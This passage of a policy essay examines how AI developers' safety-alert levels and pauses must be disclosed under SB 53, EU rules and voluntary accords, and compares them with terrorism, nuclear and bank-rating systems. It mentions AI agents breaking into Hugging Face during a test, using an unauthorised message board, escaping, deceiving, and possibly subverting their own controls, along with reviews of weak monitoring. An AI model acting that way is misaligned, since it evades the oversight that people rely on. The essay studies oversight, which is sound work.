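Companies can leave some information out of the documents they publish. SB 53 allows redactions that protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The company has to describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full text for five years. The EU Code lets a company omit information from its public summaries if publishing it would weaken the company's safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information, but the AI Office gets a fuller version.

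SB 53 gives staff strong but narrow protection. It covers employees whose job includes dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents, when they report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone in the company with the power to act. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law or poses a "specific and substantial danger" through a catastrophic risk. If an employee shows that reporting contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

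None of this protects an employee who calls a newspaper. The EU directive sometimes does, for example when the authorities have failed to act on an earlier report. It has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

### If the level rises and nothing has happened

A developer might raise an unreleased model's hazard rating to "Critical" and then pause its training, even though nobody has been hurt and the model has deceived no one. SB 53's incident clause would not apply, because neither decision is an incident.

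Even the break-in at Hugging Face might not have had to be reported. No one reported any deaths or injuries, so the best argument for a duty to report would have been deception by the agents. They had used an unauthorised message board, but they did so during a hacking test, and lawyers could argue over whether OpenAI had designed the test to bring out such behaviour. If OpenAI did file a report, it was confidential.

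SB 53 also requires a developer to publish a report, including a summary of its risk assessments, when it releases a new model. Using a model inside the company doesn't count as a release, and neither does giving outsiders access to test it. A developer that holds back a worrying model therefore has to tell the public less than one that releases it. That made more sense when the main fear was what customers might do with a model, but many of the incidents of summer 2026 happened during companies' own tests.

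Another clause requires a large developer to publish any material change to its safety framework, with a justification, within 30 days. It would cover OpenAI's planned rewrite if the rewrite changes the document it uses to comply with SB 53. The clause does not apply when a company raises its alert level under its existing rules.

The clause on internal use is the most likely to apply to our imaginary developer. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it proposes, a large developer must summarise for the state office any assessment it has made of whether using its models internally could contribute to a catastrophe. If the company raised its level because of such an assessment, the state should eventually learn of the assessment. But the duty covers assessments rather than decisions, so the company could leave out the pause. A rating based on what criminals might do with a released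 model might not count as an assessment of risk from internal use.

The summaries would be slow even if they were complete. If OpenAI sent them at the end of each calendar quarter, its conclusion of 6 August that Astra might be Critical would have reached the state by 30 September, 55 days later, while the public read about it on 7 August. If OpenAI finished assessing the escape of 20 September in October, its summary would arrive at the end of December, 102 days after the event, while the public learned of it after five days. Officials must also limit access to the summaries to people with a specific need to know, which is sensible for security but leaves few people able to react.

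A company could commit itself to faster disclosure by promising in its published framework to announce every change of level. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, with a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, so the promise would be enforceable.

OpenAI and Anthropic have put their legal commitments and their more ambitious ones in separate documents. OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework, which sets out its legal commitments, on 28 May. Its Preparedness Framework, which contains the halt rule for Critical models, covers practices that go beyond the law. The governance framework applies to released models, and to internal ones only "in some cases", where a model might get around oversight. California therefore probably cannot enforce the halt rule under this clause.

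Anthropic's critics have made a similar complaint about its legal document, the "frontier compliance framework". One of them, Nathan Calvin, charges that the document has no binding provisions on internal use, according to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the arrangement as necessary for flexibility.

Anthropic promises in its Responsible Scaling Policy to publish an analysis of a significantly riskier internal model within 30 days, so if Calvin is right about the compliance framework, breaking that promise would not by itself violate this part of SB 53. Amodei has a point about flexibility, since a company that can be fined for breaking a promise has a reason to promise less. But readers of a company's safety policy may easily assume that it is legally enforceable.

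SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made reasonably and in good faith. The ban does not require a company to announce a pause, but it makes it legally risky for a company that has just stopped training over a safety fear to tell reporters that everything is normal. This makes a developer's reassurance somewhat more believable, and its refusal to reassure more revealing. Refusing to comment gives nothing away only if the company always refuses, as with "no comment" on DEFCON.

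New York's law will leave much the same gap when it takes effect in January, because its 72-hour deadline applies only once something triggers it. According to the law firm Wiley, the state's new office can write rules, so it may be able to ask for more later without a new statute. Davis Polk, another law firm, notes that the office can also accept compliance with federal incident-reporting rules in place of the state's own.

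The EU rules give officials more chances to find out. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will need more than 10^25 operations to train, so officials may know that a large model exists before its release. But that notice is about the model's size, and a developer that later pauses does not have to send another.

A company must also update its report on a released model if it has reason to think that its grounds for accepting the risks no longer hold. OpenAI's framework commits it to do so after completing a new risk assessment, and to consider updating the reports on its most capable models every six months regardless. Raising the alert level over a model already on sale could therefore oblige a developer to tell the AI Office. Astra was unreleased in August, so it did not yet need such a report. GPT-5.6 Sol, which took part in the break-in,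 was already on the market, so the incident could have required an updated model report as well as an incident report.

### The executive order and the accord

A US executive order of June 2026 deals with early access to models for federal testers. This access helps the government find out what a model can do, but it is less useful for finding out that a developer has stopped a training run, because there may be no finished model to test. Testing also does not reveal which precautions the developer has in force. A White House official called OpenAI's August notice about the Astra delay voluntary, which suggests that officials did not think the order required it.

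The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which AI companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, is voluntary. The companies pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire auditors and form internal safety teams by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later. Agreeing to hire an auditor does not commit a company to telling the government when its alert level goes up, but the January standards could include that commitment.

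### Assessors inside the companies

Embedded assessors are outside evaluators who have inside access to a developer and some right to publish what they find. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving six people from METR access similar to its own employees'. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that they have company equipment and workspace. Anthropic compared them to the examiners who work inside banks.

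According to Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic cannot veto what the independent evaluators publish, but it can require narrow redactions. The company argues that it cannot publish everything because some of the information would help attackers and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive.

OpenAI followed in November. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: METR, Transluce, and two AI safety research firms, Apollo Research and Goodfire. They publish independently within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. The projects are short and specific. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of on-site work to check whether OpenAI's own alignment tests catch behaviour such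 as deception. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff will spend four months studying whether models try to subvert their own controls or those of their successors.

This was less than Sam Altman had promised on 12 September, when he pledged to match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that many safety researchers thought the programme fell far short. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) was glad to see the programme happen at all, and thought it plausibly met the White House accord but clearly did not meet Altman's pledge.

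By early December, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, had publicly complained that OpenAI was treating the agreed assessment as covering only "one part of one model's training" (Faisal, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*, 2026). OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. Researchers at the Nightingale Collective, which had found the agents' posts on the German wiki, said the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definite finding (EconoTimes, *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, 2026).

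The public heard about this dispute within three weeks of the programme's announcement. Apollo had insisted on the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work, which it calls "meta-transparency". This right matters because an assessor without it might report that it found no problems but be unable to add that it saw only a small part of the training.

An embedded assessor might well learn that a developer's alert level had gone up. Someone working on site would probably notice a halt as large as OpenAI's in September, much as reservists' families noticed the 1973 alert. But an assessor with a narrow scope might not be free to investigate. Even if the scope were wide, the company's rights to redact or delay could limit what was published and when, and a careful assessment takes much longer to produce than a news report.

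### What METR read and the public could not

In August 2026, Anthropic published a risk report covering its models as of July. METR, which had read a fuller, private version, published two reviews of the report, in October and November, that show how much a public version can leave out.

The October review examined Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophe from its models acting against human wishes was low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do that kind of harm, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic had left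 out of the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Someone who read only the public report could have reached METR's verdict of "low" for a worse reason, by relying more on the monitoring, whereas METR relied on the models' limited ability. The difference hardly mattered in July, but limited ability is the one reassurance that is almost certain to weaken as models improve. If Anthropic had published a safety-alert level instead of a long report, the level could have been correct and still left people trusting the monitoring too much.

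METR did this review before the embedded arrangement began, and on less favourable terms. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal report, and Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review. To Anthropic's credit, it made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions during Anthropic's review. Still, a veto can affect what the public knows even when a company leaves the published reviews untouched, because readers cannot tell whether the company blocked others.

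METR's November review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), covered AI speeding up AI research and is even more relevant to alert levels. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic's models of 15 July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, which depends partly on whether AI progress has doubled in speed.

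The two versions of the report gave different impressions of how close the company was. The public version described the speed-up from AI as "not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below 2, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's own indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

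The public statement was compatible with the private estimate, but a reader could not have told from it whether Anthropic was at 1.2 or 1.97. Any alert level with a sharp boundary has this serious weakness, because a company just below the line can truthfully publish the lower level without disclosing the doubt. Here the public learned of the doubt on 5 November, 113 days after the date of the models in question.

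METR had unusually good access for this work. Between August and late October, it saw internal training measurements and test scores for unreleased models, and interviewed researchers. Most of the team concluded that by October Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They were far from certain, and would not have been surprised if the pace were 1.3 or 3 times the old one. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

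Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. The second reason deserves some weight, because publishing ways to speed up AI progress could increase the risk that the report was meant to assess. But outsiders can't easily tell whether a redaction was made for that reason or to protect a commercial lead. METR at least had the right to reveal that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

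AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that it is too early to talk of auditing AI companies, because they do not yet make standardised claims that an auditor could check and the science of measuring loss of control is young. If experts disagree about how to judge the evidence, giving it to six of them in confidence won't resolve much.

The private reviews have still been more than a formality. In May, METR (2026) published a review of Anthropic's February report, in which Anthropic judged the risk of catastrophe from automated research to be very low. METR, which had seen some non-public material, concluded that the report did not adequately support that judgement.

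## What happens when a current alert level is public?

Outside reviews like METR's can take months to reach the public. Governments announce some alert levels as soon as they change, so there are decades of evidence about how people respond. The United States had a colour-coded terrorism scale from 2002 to 2011, the United Kingdom has published its terrorism threat level since 2006, and American nuclear plants declare emergencies on a four-step scale. Indifference to public alerts has been a more common problem than panic, although officials have sometimes worried that an alert would cause panic.

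### The American colour scale

The Homeland Security Advisory System took effect on 12 March 2002, six months after the September 11 attacks. Its five levels ran from green (low risk) through blue, yellow and orange to red (severe). The alert level started at yellow and never went lower, according to a fact sheet from the broadcaster KION. Officials raised the national level to orange five times, all before 2004, for 10 to 30 days each time. These periods totaled 93 days, so the national level was yellow for about 97% of the system's nine years.

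Three later increases covered only particular targets: financial firms around New York and Washington in 2004, mass transit in 2005 and aviation in 2006. The aviation alert included the only use of red, which applied to flights from Britain for three days. Air travel then stayed at orange until the government abolished the scale more than four years later.

*Color Bind* (Shapiro and Cohen, 2007) traces much of the trouble to the government's failure to plan, at the start, how to respond to each level. The White House office that designed the scale, drawing partly on DEFCON, expected agencies and local officials to spend a year working out those responses. They had more pressing things to do and never wrote the plans. So an orange alert, unlike a DEFCON level, mostly came with no instructions.

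The advice was also vague. The notice for the orange alert of May 2003 listed nuclear plants, dams, petrol stations, trains, bridges and banks as possible targets, and suggested that businesses consider installing caller ID. That December, officials raised the level and told the public to go ahead with their holiday trips. Kenneth Allen, who ran a group called the Partnership for Public Warning, asked Congress why nobody needed to change their behaviour if the threat was serious. In two large national exercises, in 2003 and 2005, participants were unsure what each agency should do at the red level.

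In separate polls from 2003 and early 2004, 73% of respondents could name the current alert level and 57% thought the system provided useful information, but only 9% had changed their daily routine because of an alert.

Local officials also responded less over time. Police in Phoenix, Arizona, worked twelve-hour shifts during the first orange alert but did nothing as unusual during later ones. Utah raised its own level for the first alert, then stayed at yellow for the next ones because it had so little specific information. These are only anecdotes, but they concern people whose job was to respond and who often had no federal money to cover the cost.

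Warning fatigue is the loss of attention that follows repeated alerts after which nothing happens. Shapiro and Cohen explain it with Bayes' rule. Suppose people think that an attack is coming in 2% of months, and that officials would raise the level in 80% of those months and in 4% of the others. (These numbers are invented.) After an alert, people should put the chance of an attack at

(0.02 × 0.80) / (0.02 × 0.80 + 0.98 × 0.04) ≈ 29%.

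If several uneventful alerts convince people that officials raise the level in 15% of quiet months, the same alert implies only a 10% chance of an attack. An alert that scares off attackers looks like a false alarm, so even a successful system can lose credibility. The chance is also spread over many targets. If there is a 29% chance of an attack and 1,000 equally likely targets, the manager of any one target faces about a 1 in 3,450 chance that it will be attacked.

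### Did the president gain from the alerts?

In February 2003, with war in Iraq approaching, the Bush administration lowered the alert level from orange to yellow. Officials said the intelligence had changed and the Hajj had ended. But Shapiro and Cohen write that the administration wanted to be able to raise the level when the war began without going to red, which an unnamed official told the press "could create a real panic". The level went back up on 17 March.

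By August 2004, 40% of Americans thought increases in the terror alert level were at least partly political. Tom Ridge, the first homeland security secretary, later recalled that some people had been "really aggressive" about raising the level, and that his department had sometimes resisted, asking, "For that?"

In *The Effects of Government-Issued Terror Warnings on Presidential Approval Ratings* (2004), the sociologist Robb Willer tested whether the president benefited from terror warnings. According to Shapiro and Cohen, he found that President Bush's approval in Gallup polls rose by an average of three points after the alert level was raised. It rose by 2.75 points after major terror warnings of any kind, when Willer controlled for the economy and other events. Approval of Bush's handling of the economy also rose, although a terror warning gives no information about how well he was handling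 it.

Willer compared polls over time, which can show that approval rose after warnings but not that anyone issued them for that reason. The three-point average is fragile because it rests on so few alerts. The March 2003 alert came three days before the invasion of Iraq, when Bush's approval jumped 13 points. Spread over the five national alerts, that jump alone would produce an average rise of 2.6 points. The December alert came a week after the news of Saddam Hussein's capture. The 2.75-point figure deserves more weight because of the controls, but it is still hard to separate a warning's effect from that of surrounding events.

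### Why the colours went

In 2009 a Homeland Security Advisory Council task force reviewed the scale. In the text posted on Security Debrief, its members found indifference to the system at best and "a disturbing lack of public confidence" at worst. They still thought a warning system had "enduring merit", according to the library bulletin *Report Recommends Simpler Homeland Security Advisory System* (2009), but wanted three levels with clearer definitions. They could not agree whether to keep the colours.

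In April 2011 the government replaced the standing level with the National Terrorism Advisory System, which issues an alert only when there is a threat to report. Sacramento County's *The National Terrorism Advisory System (NTAS)* explains that each alert has an expiry date, so nobody has to decide to cancel it.

Four years later, *The Problem of Warning* (Grossman, 2015) found that the new system had issued no alerts since it began, even after the Boston Marathon bombing of 2013. This avoided warning fatigue, but it also meant that nobody knew whether people would take an alert seriously.

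### The British threat level

Britain's threat level was secret until 2006, but it leaked in 2005. On 26 May that year, the Joint Terrorism Analysis Centre (JTAC), a government body that assesses the threat from international terrorism, lowered the level. On 7 July, suicide bombers killed 52 people in London. The New York Times obtained JTAC's report, and the coverage focused on the report's judgement that no group had both the intent and the capability to attack. It largely ignored the report's caution that an attack might come without warning.

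The Intelligence and Security Committee's *ISC Report* (2006) concluded that lowering the level had probably not affected the chances of preventing the attacks. Nobody had told the transport companies about the change, because their precautions depended on a separate level for their sector. The committee questioned the usefulness of a level that could change "with little or no practical effect". It also asked for more openness, because people were bound to misread a system that nobody had explained to them.

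The UK government began publishing the national threat level on 1 August 2006. The level runs from low (an attack is highly unlikely) through moderate, substantial and severe to critical (an attack is highly likely in the near future). The government's *Threat Levels* (2006), released at the launch, explains that JTAC decides the level and informs ministers. It also states that threat levels "do not require specific responses from the public".

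Police, businesses and public buildings act on the UK's terrorism threat level, using three response levels of their own. ProtectUK's *Threat Levels*, guidance from a police-run service, lists the response as "normal" for the two lowest threat levels, "heightened" for substantial and severe, and "exceptional" for critical. Individual sites keep their measures secret so that terrorists cannot plan around them. The public therefore gets an estimate of the danger but only a general idea of readiness.

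Under this arrangement, the standard response stays at "heightened" when the level moves between substantial and severe. This happened on 30 April 2026, when the level was raised to severe after a stabbing in Golders Green, London, though ProtectUK (2026) still advised businesses to review their plans. The UK Government's *UK National Threat Level raised to SEVERE* (2026) asked the public to be "alert but not alarmed" and explained that the threat had been rising for some time before the stabbing.

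Two weeks later the security minister, Dan Jarvis, told Parliament in *National security developments and the national threat level* that "severe" means an attack is highly likely in the next six months. The 2006 definitions gave no time period, so the current definition is easier to check against events. Jarvis has also started a review of the system, which covers terrorism but not threats from foreign states.

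Surveys suggest that public concern about terrorism follows the level loosely, if at all. JTAC lowered the level from severe to substantial in February 2022, but the UK Government's *Annex C* reports that the share of people who felt safe from terrorism stayed at about 66% from January 2022 to January 2023. YouGov's *Where the Conservatives were generally seen to be handling terrorism well* reports that the share who thought attacks very likely rose from 20% in January 2024 to 32%, while the level stayed at substantial. Neither result isolates the effect of the level, and the government's sample was not random. But they are evidence that changes in the level do not strongly affect how safe people feel.

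News reports can also present an old alert level as new. In 2010 a county council warned more than 10,000 pupils about the risk of terrorism on school trips to London. Newspapers stressed that the threat was "severe", but most did not mention that it had been severe since January. One member of a YouGov panel suggested publishing the level regularly, alongside the weather forecast.

The most troubling case is the Manchester Arena bombing of 22 May 2017, in which 22 people died. The threat level had been severe for two years and nine months, according to a witness quoted in ITV News' *British Transport Police "let the public down"* (2020). The Manchester Arena Inquiry found that police officers had ignored an instruction to finish their breaks by 9 p.m., so no officer was in the public areas of the complex when the bomber left the foyer at 9:10 and returned at 9:33. ASIS International reported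 that the inquiry's chairman, John Saunders, thought the emergency services were poorly prepared partly because people did not really believe an attack could happen to them, despite the high threat level.

One attack cannot show whether people would have been more or less alert without a published level. The inquiry mainly blamed the arena's operator, its security contractor and the transport police, for failures such as poor training and a blind spot in the camera coverage. But the level had been "severe" for almost three years, so it gave nobody a reason to be more careful that night than on any other.

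### Emergencies at nuclear plants

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, defines four emergency classes for American nuclear plants. They date from 1980, the year after the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania.

| Class | State of the plant | What it means for people nearby |
|---|---|---|
| Notification of Unusual Event | Safety may have worsened | No release that needs a response |
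| Alert | Safety has worsened substantially, or may have | Any release should be small |
| Site Area Emergency | Major safety functions have failed or probably will | Officials prepare to protect the public |
| General Emergency | The reactor core is badly damaged or soon will be, and containment could fail | The plant recommends shelter or evacuation |

The plant's operator declares the class, using thresholds fixed in advance, such as a radiation reading or a loss of outside power. Once there are signs that a threshold has been crossed, the operator has 15 minutes to declare the emergency and another 15 to notify state and local authorities. It must notify the NRC immediately after that, and within an hour of the declaration. The NRC posts reports of these events on its website every working day. In August 2011, for example, an earthquake cut off outside power to the North Anna plant in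 Virginia. The operator declared an Alert, and nobody had to evacuate.

A nuclear plant's operator has a reason to avoid declaring an emergency there. Fixed thresholds, short deadlines and resident federal inspectors make a declaration harder to delay. It is hard to tell how much difference publishing the reports makes, because plants would have to warn the authorities even if the reports were secret. No American plant has declared a General Emergency since the emergency classes took effect, so the most important declaration has been made only in exercises.

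### Panic and false alarms

Three Mile Island is also the best American example of people doing far more than officials asked. Two days into the accident, Pennsylvania's governor advised pregnant women and preschool children within five miles to leave, which applied to a few thousand people. From a telephone survey for the NRC, Cynthia Flynn (1979) estimated that about 144,000 people within 15 miles left. Many of them gave confusing information as one of their reasons, but the survey can't show what they would have done with clearer advice.

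Leaving was an overreaction to the official advice, but it was not mass panic. Most people drove away in an orderly fashion and stayed with friends or relatives. In *Panic: Myth or Reality?* (2002), the sociologist Lee Clarke reviewed wider research, which likewise found that people in disasters rarely lose control. Researchers mostly interview survivors and reconstruct what happened. This method is good at finding patterns across many disasters, though survivors may remember being calmer than they were. The research also draws largely on fires, floods and storms, which people can see. The evidence against stampedes is strong and weakens the argument for avoiding red in 2003, but it is less relevant to months of worry over a danger that nobody can see.

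The best evidence of harm from false alarms comes from tornado warnings. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter, 2009) studied American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 and found that similar tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of earlier warnings had been false. Where that share was one standard deviation higher, roughly the typical difference between areas, deaths were 12% to 29% higher and injuries 14% to 32% higher.

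Simmons and Sutter measured deaths and injuries, which are better evidence than what people say they would do. But they did not observe anyone ignoring a warning, and areas with many false alarms may differ in ways that their controls missed. In *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019), JungKyu Lim, Brooke Fisher Liu and Michael Egnoto surveyed 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States and found no such effect. A county's actual false-alarm rate did not predict whether its residents said they took shelter. People also overestimated how accurate the warnings were. Both findings could be right if a few people stop taking shelter and they are the ones at greatest risk.

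### Meaning, action and motive

| | US colour scale | UK threat level | US nuclear plants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets it | Political appointees | JTAC, independently of ministers | The operator, under federal rules |
| What a step means | Risk, combining likelihood and severity | Likelihood of an attack | The condition of the plant |
| Action attached | Little that was specific | Response levels for sites; vigilance for the public | Notification, staffing and, at the top, shelter or evacuation |
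| Main weakness | Distrust and fatigue | Long periods at one level | The operator judges itself |

Published levels seem to work better when each has a set meaning and a specified action, at least for the officials who have to respond. Shapiro and Cohen wanted the US government to agree in advance with states and companies on measures for each colour. They pointed to France, where each level requires specific precautions, such as replacing rubbish bins with plastic bags, but they did not show that this had made anyone safer. They thought even the colour scale had some value because it gave agencies a common language for their plans.

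The comparison with nuclear plants makes fixed definitions look better than they are. A plant operator can measure radiation or a loss of power, while JTAC has to judge a threat from fragments of intelligence, however its levels are defined. The systems also differ in too many other ways to tell how much of the difference in their results is due to the definitions.

For the public, knowing what to do at an alert level matters more than knowing how the level is defined. The security expert Bruce Schneier argued in *Modifying the Color-Coded Threat Alert System* (2009) that an alert is ineffective if it frightens people without giving them anything to do. An ordinary person could do little in response to a published AI safety-alert level, beyond limiting an AI agent's access to their accounts or asking a politician what the government was doing about it. Knowing what to do isn't always enough,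 either. People know to take shelter when they hear a tornado warning, but false alarms may still lead to deaths.

The evidence on independence is thinner. The Bush administration damaged trust in the colour scale by adjusting it for convenience. JTAC's separation from ministers removes the most obvious reason to suspect it of doing the same, but this independence did not make the staff at Manchester Arena vigilant. A president who may gain from an alert will have trouble persuading people that it is real. Nuclear operators are not independent either, but an emergency is bad for their business, so people will believe them when they declare one and have less reason to trust them when they don't.

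## What happens when only officials know, or the public learns later?

The fear that bad news will cause panic is most reasonable in banking. Depositors who hear that a bank is weak and withdraw their money make it weaker, which gives everyone else a reason to follow, whereas people who flee a hurricane don't make it stronger. For this reason, American regulators tell each bank the rating they give it but don't tell the public.

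### A secret rating for every bank

The rating is called CAMELS, after the six things examiners assess: capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity (how easily the bank can find cash) and sensitivity to market risk. They score each one, and the bank as a whole, from 1 to 5. A 1 is the best score, unlike on the DEFCON scale, where 1 is the highest alert.

The regulators own the rating, and a bank that reveals its rating without permission breaks the law. The *Interagency Advisory on the Confidentiality of the Supervisory Rating* (OCC, FDIC, Federal Reserve and OTS, 2005) warned of criminal penalties after insurers began asking banks for their ratings. It told banks to refer insurers to public information instead, such as quarterly accounts, credit ratings and any published enforcement orders.

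The advisory does not explain why the rating is secret. Defenders of the policy usually argue that publishing a 4 could start the run that examiners feared, and that bankers would be less frank with examiners if they expected publicity. As with DEFCON, outsiders make their own estimates, though with much better data. American Banker's *Bank Exam Ratings May Not Be as Secret as You Think* describes analysts who produce a "Caels" score, which omits the M because management is hard to judge from outside.

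The public does get some combined results. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, also supervises many banks and rates large banking groups on a separate scale. Campbell (2026), in *Large bank ratings improve under revised Fed review system*, reported that the Federal Reserve considered roughly 80% of the groups with more than $100 billion in assets well managed, a sharp increase from 2024. But the Federal Reserve had also changed the rating system, so the increase alone does not show how much the banks had improved.

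### What the supervisors of Silicon Valley Bank knew

The public loses little by not knowing about a danger if a regulator knows and will always act on it. The failure of Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) in March 2023 is a good test of whether regulators do act, because the Federal Reserve later published much of what its supervisors had known.

SVB had put its depositors' money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. On 8 March it announced a $1.8 billion loss and a plan to raise capital. Depositors withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and the bank expected them to withdraw another $100 billion the day after, for a total of about 85% of its deposits. California's regulator closed the bank on 10 March.

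SVB then had 31 open supervisory findings, meaning problems that supervisors had told it to fix. Similar banks had about a third as many, according to the Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary* of its 2023 review. Yet supervisors had not downgraded SVB between 2017 and August 2022. They rated its management satisfactory from 2017 to 2021, and still gave its liquidity the top score, "Strong", in May 2021.

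Supervisors still moved slowly after SVB's downgrade in August 2022. They spent more than seven months preparing an informal enforcement agreement, and the bank failed before they delivered it or finished lowering its score for market risk, which covers interest rates. In January 2023, officials who oversee large banks discussed this planned downgrade and had no concerns about SVB's ratings. The Federal Reserve's *Additional Topics* records that they thought the liquidity rating could still go up or down.

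The old ratings caused some of the delay. In November 2021 examiners found six serious problems with SVB's liquidity management, but staff questioned whether it was reasonable to change the bank's satisfactory rating so soon after issuing it that July. Staff also told the Federal Reserve's reviewers that they had felt pressure to collect more evidence before criticising a bank. In 2021 staff warned SVB to expect an enforcement agreement about its computer systems, then dropped the plan because they thought policymakers would not pursue it.

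The reasons for the slowness are disputed. The 2023 review partly blamed a loosening of bank rules after 2018. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, later commissioned an outside firm, Starling, to look again. Times of Oman's *Fed review finds supervisory delays contributed to Silicon Valley Bank failure* (2026) reported Starling's first findings that supervisors knew, or should have known, about the main weaknesses by March 2022 but were afraid to act unless they were certain of being right. Starling did not think the looser rules had caused the delay. In its second report, Starling found that supervisors had done a lot without fixing the problems, and blamed the division of authority between Washington and the regional Reserve Banks (EconoTimes, *Fed's Bowman details bank supervision overhaul after SVB failure*, 2026).

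Starling's view of the rules deserves some caution. In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), senators pointed out that the firm appeared to have close ties to Randal Quarles, who designed the looser rules, and that Bowman had voted for them. But both reviews found that supervisors identified serious problems and failed to get them fixed in time, even though the reviewers had quite different reasons to be kind or harsh.

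Supervisors may also have focused on the wrong problems. Testimony published by the House Oversight Committee (2023) argued that supervisors were already assertive, but that their work had come to resemble management consulting. The list of 31 findings supports this. About a dozen concerned computer systems and data, and only one concerned interest-rate risk, issued less than four months before the bank failed. On 4 December 2026, the council that coordinates US bank regulators finished the first comprehensive revision of CAMELS in 30 years, to focus the ratings on risks that could materially affect a bank's finances. Each regulator still has to adopt it (FFIEC, 2026).

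Publishing SVB's ratings might not have helped much. Until August 2022, they would have falsely reassured depositors. A public downgrade then could have forced the bank to raise capital while it still had time, or it could have started the run seven months earlier. Keeping them secret did not prevent the run either, because depositors were reacting to the bank's own announcement.

Signature Bank failed the same weekend as SVB, and its regulator rated its management satisfactory until the day before, according to Kilpatrick Townsend's *Regulators Offer Candid Assessment of the Root Causes*. These two failures show that a regulator can know about a danger and not deal with it. They don't show how often this happens, because when supervisors quietly fix a bank's problems, both the evidence and the bank's rating stay secret.

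### The run on Northern Rock

In September 2007, British officials saw the kind of bank run that regulators fear. Northern Rock, a mortgage lender, got less than a quarter of its funding from ordinary savers and most of the rest from financial markets, which stopped lending to it in August. The Bank of England agreed to provide emergency support. Officials planned to announce this on a Monday, then moved it up to the previous Friday because of rumours, but the BBC broke the story on the Thursday evening.

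By Friday morning savers were queuing outside the branches, and they withdrew several billion pounds over the next few days. The support was meant to show that the bank could pay, but many people took it as proof that the bank was in trouble.

Depositors had reason to join the queue. Deposit insurance covered the first £2,000 in full but only 90% of the next £33,000, so someone with £35,000 in the bank could lose £3,300. The queues shrank after the chancellor, Alistair Darling, promised on the Monday to guarantee all existing deposits.

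Mervyn King, then governor of the Bank of England, told the House of Commons Treasury Committee that he would have preferred to help Northern Rock secretly, but that European market-abuse rules prevented it. The committee's report, *The Run on the Rock* (2008), severely criticised the financial regulator for failing to deal with the bank's risky funding before the crisis.

News of official help can set off a run, but Northern Rock was in trouble before the public heard anything, because professional lenders had already stopped funding it. Savers also learned of the danger from the leak before anyone had promised to protect their money. Officials who rely on secrecy should therefore prepare a way to reassure the public in case the secret gets out. A guarantee calmed Northern Rock's savers after a statement had failed to do so.

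### Paying to avoid the central bank

Banks worry about this kind of reaction even when nobody publishes their names. An American bank that needs cash can borrow against collateral from the Federal Reserve's discount window. During the financial crisis, the Federal Reserve also auctioned loans to the same banks against the same collateral. A bank had no reason to bid a higher interest rate at the auction than the discount window charged, unless it wanted to avoid being seen at the window.

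Many banks paid more to borrow elsewhere than at the discount window. *Discount Window Stigma During the 2007–2008 Financial Crisis* (Armantier, Ghysels, Sarkar and colleagues, 2015) estimated that banks were willing to pay a premium of about 0.44 percentage points to avoid the window, and 1.26 points after Lehman Brothers failed. On a $1 billion loan for 28 days, these premiums come to roughly $340,000 and $980,000.

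The stigma existed even though the Federal Reserve did not name individual borrowers at the time. Banks may have feared a leak, or thought that rivals could work out who was borrowing. They may also have worried about what their examiners would think, and secrecy from the public would not remove that worry. An AI developer could be just as reluctant to report a raised level to a regulator, even in confidence, if it expected trouble as a result.

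### When publishing test results helps

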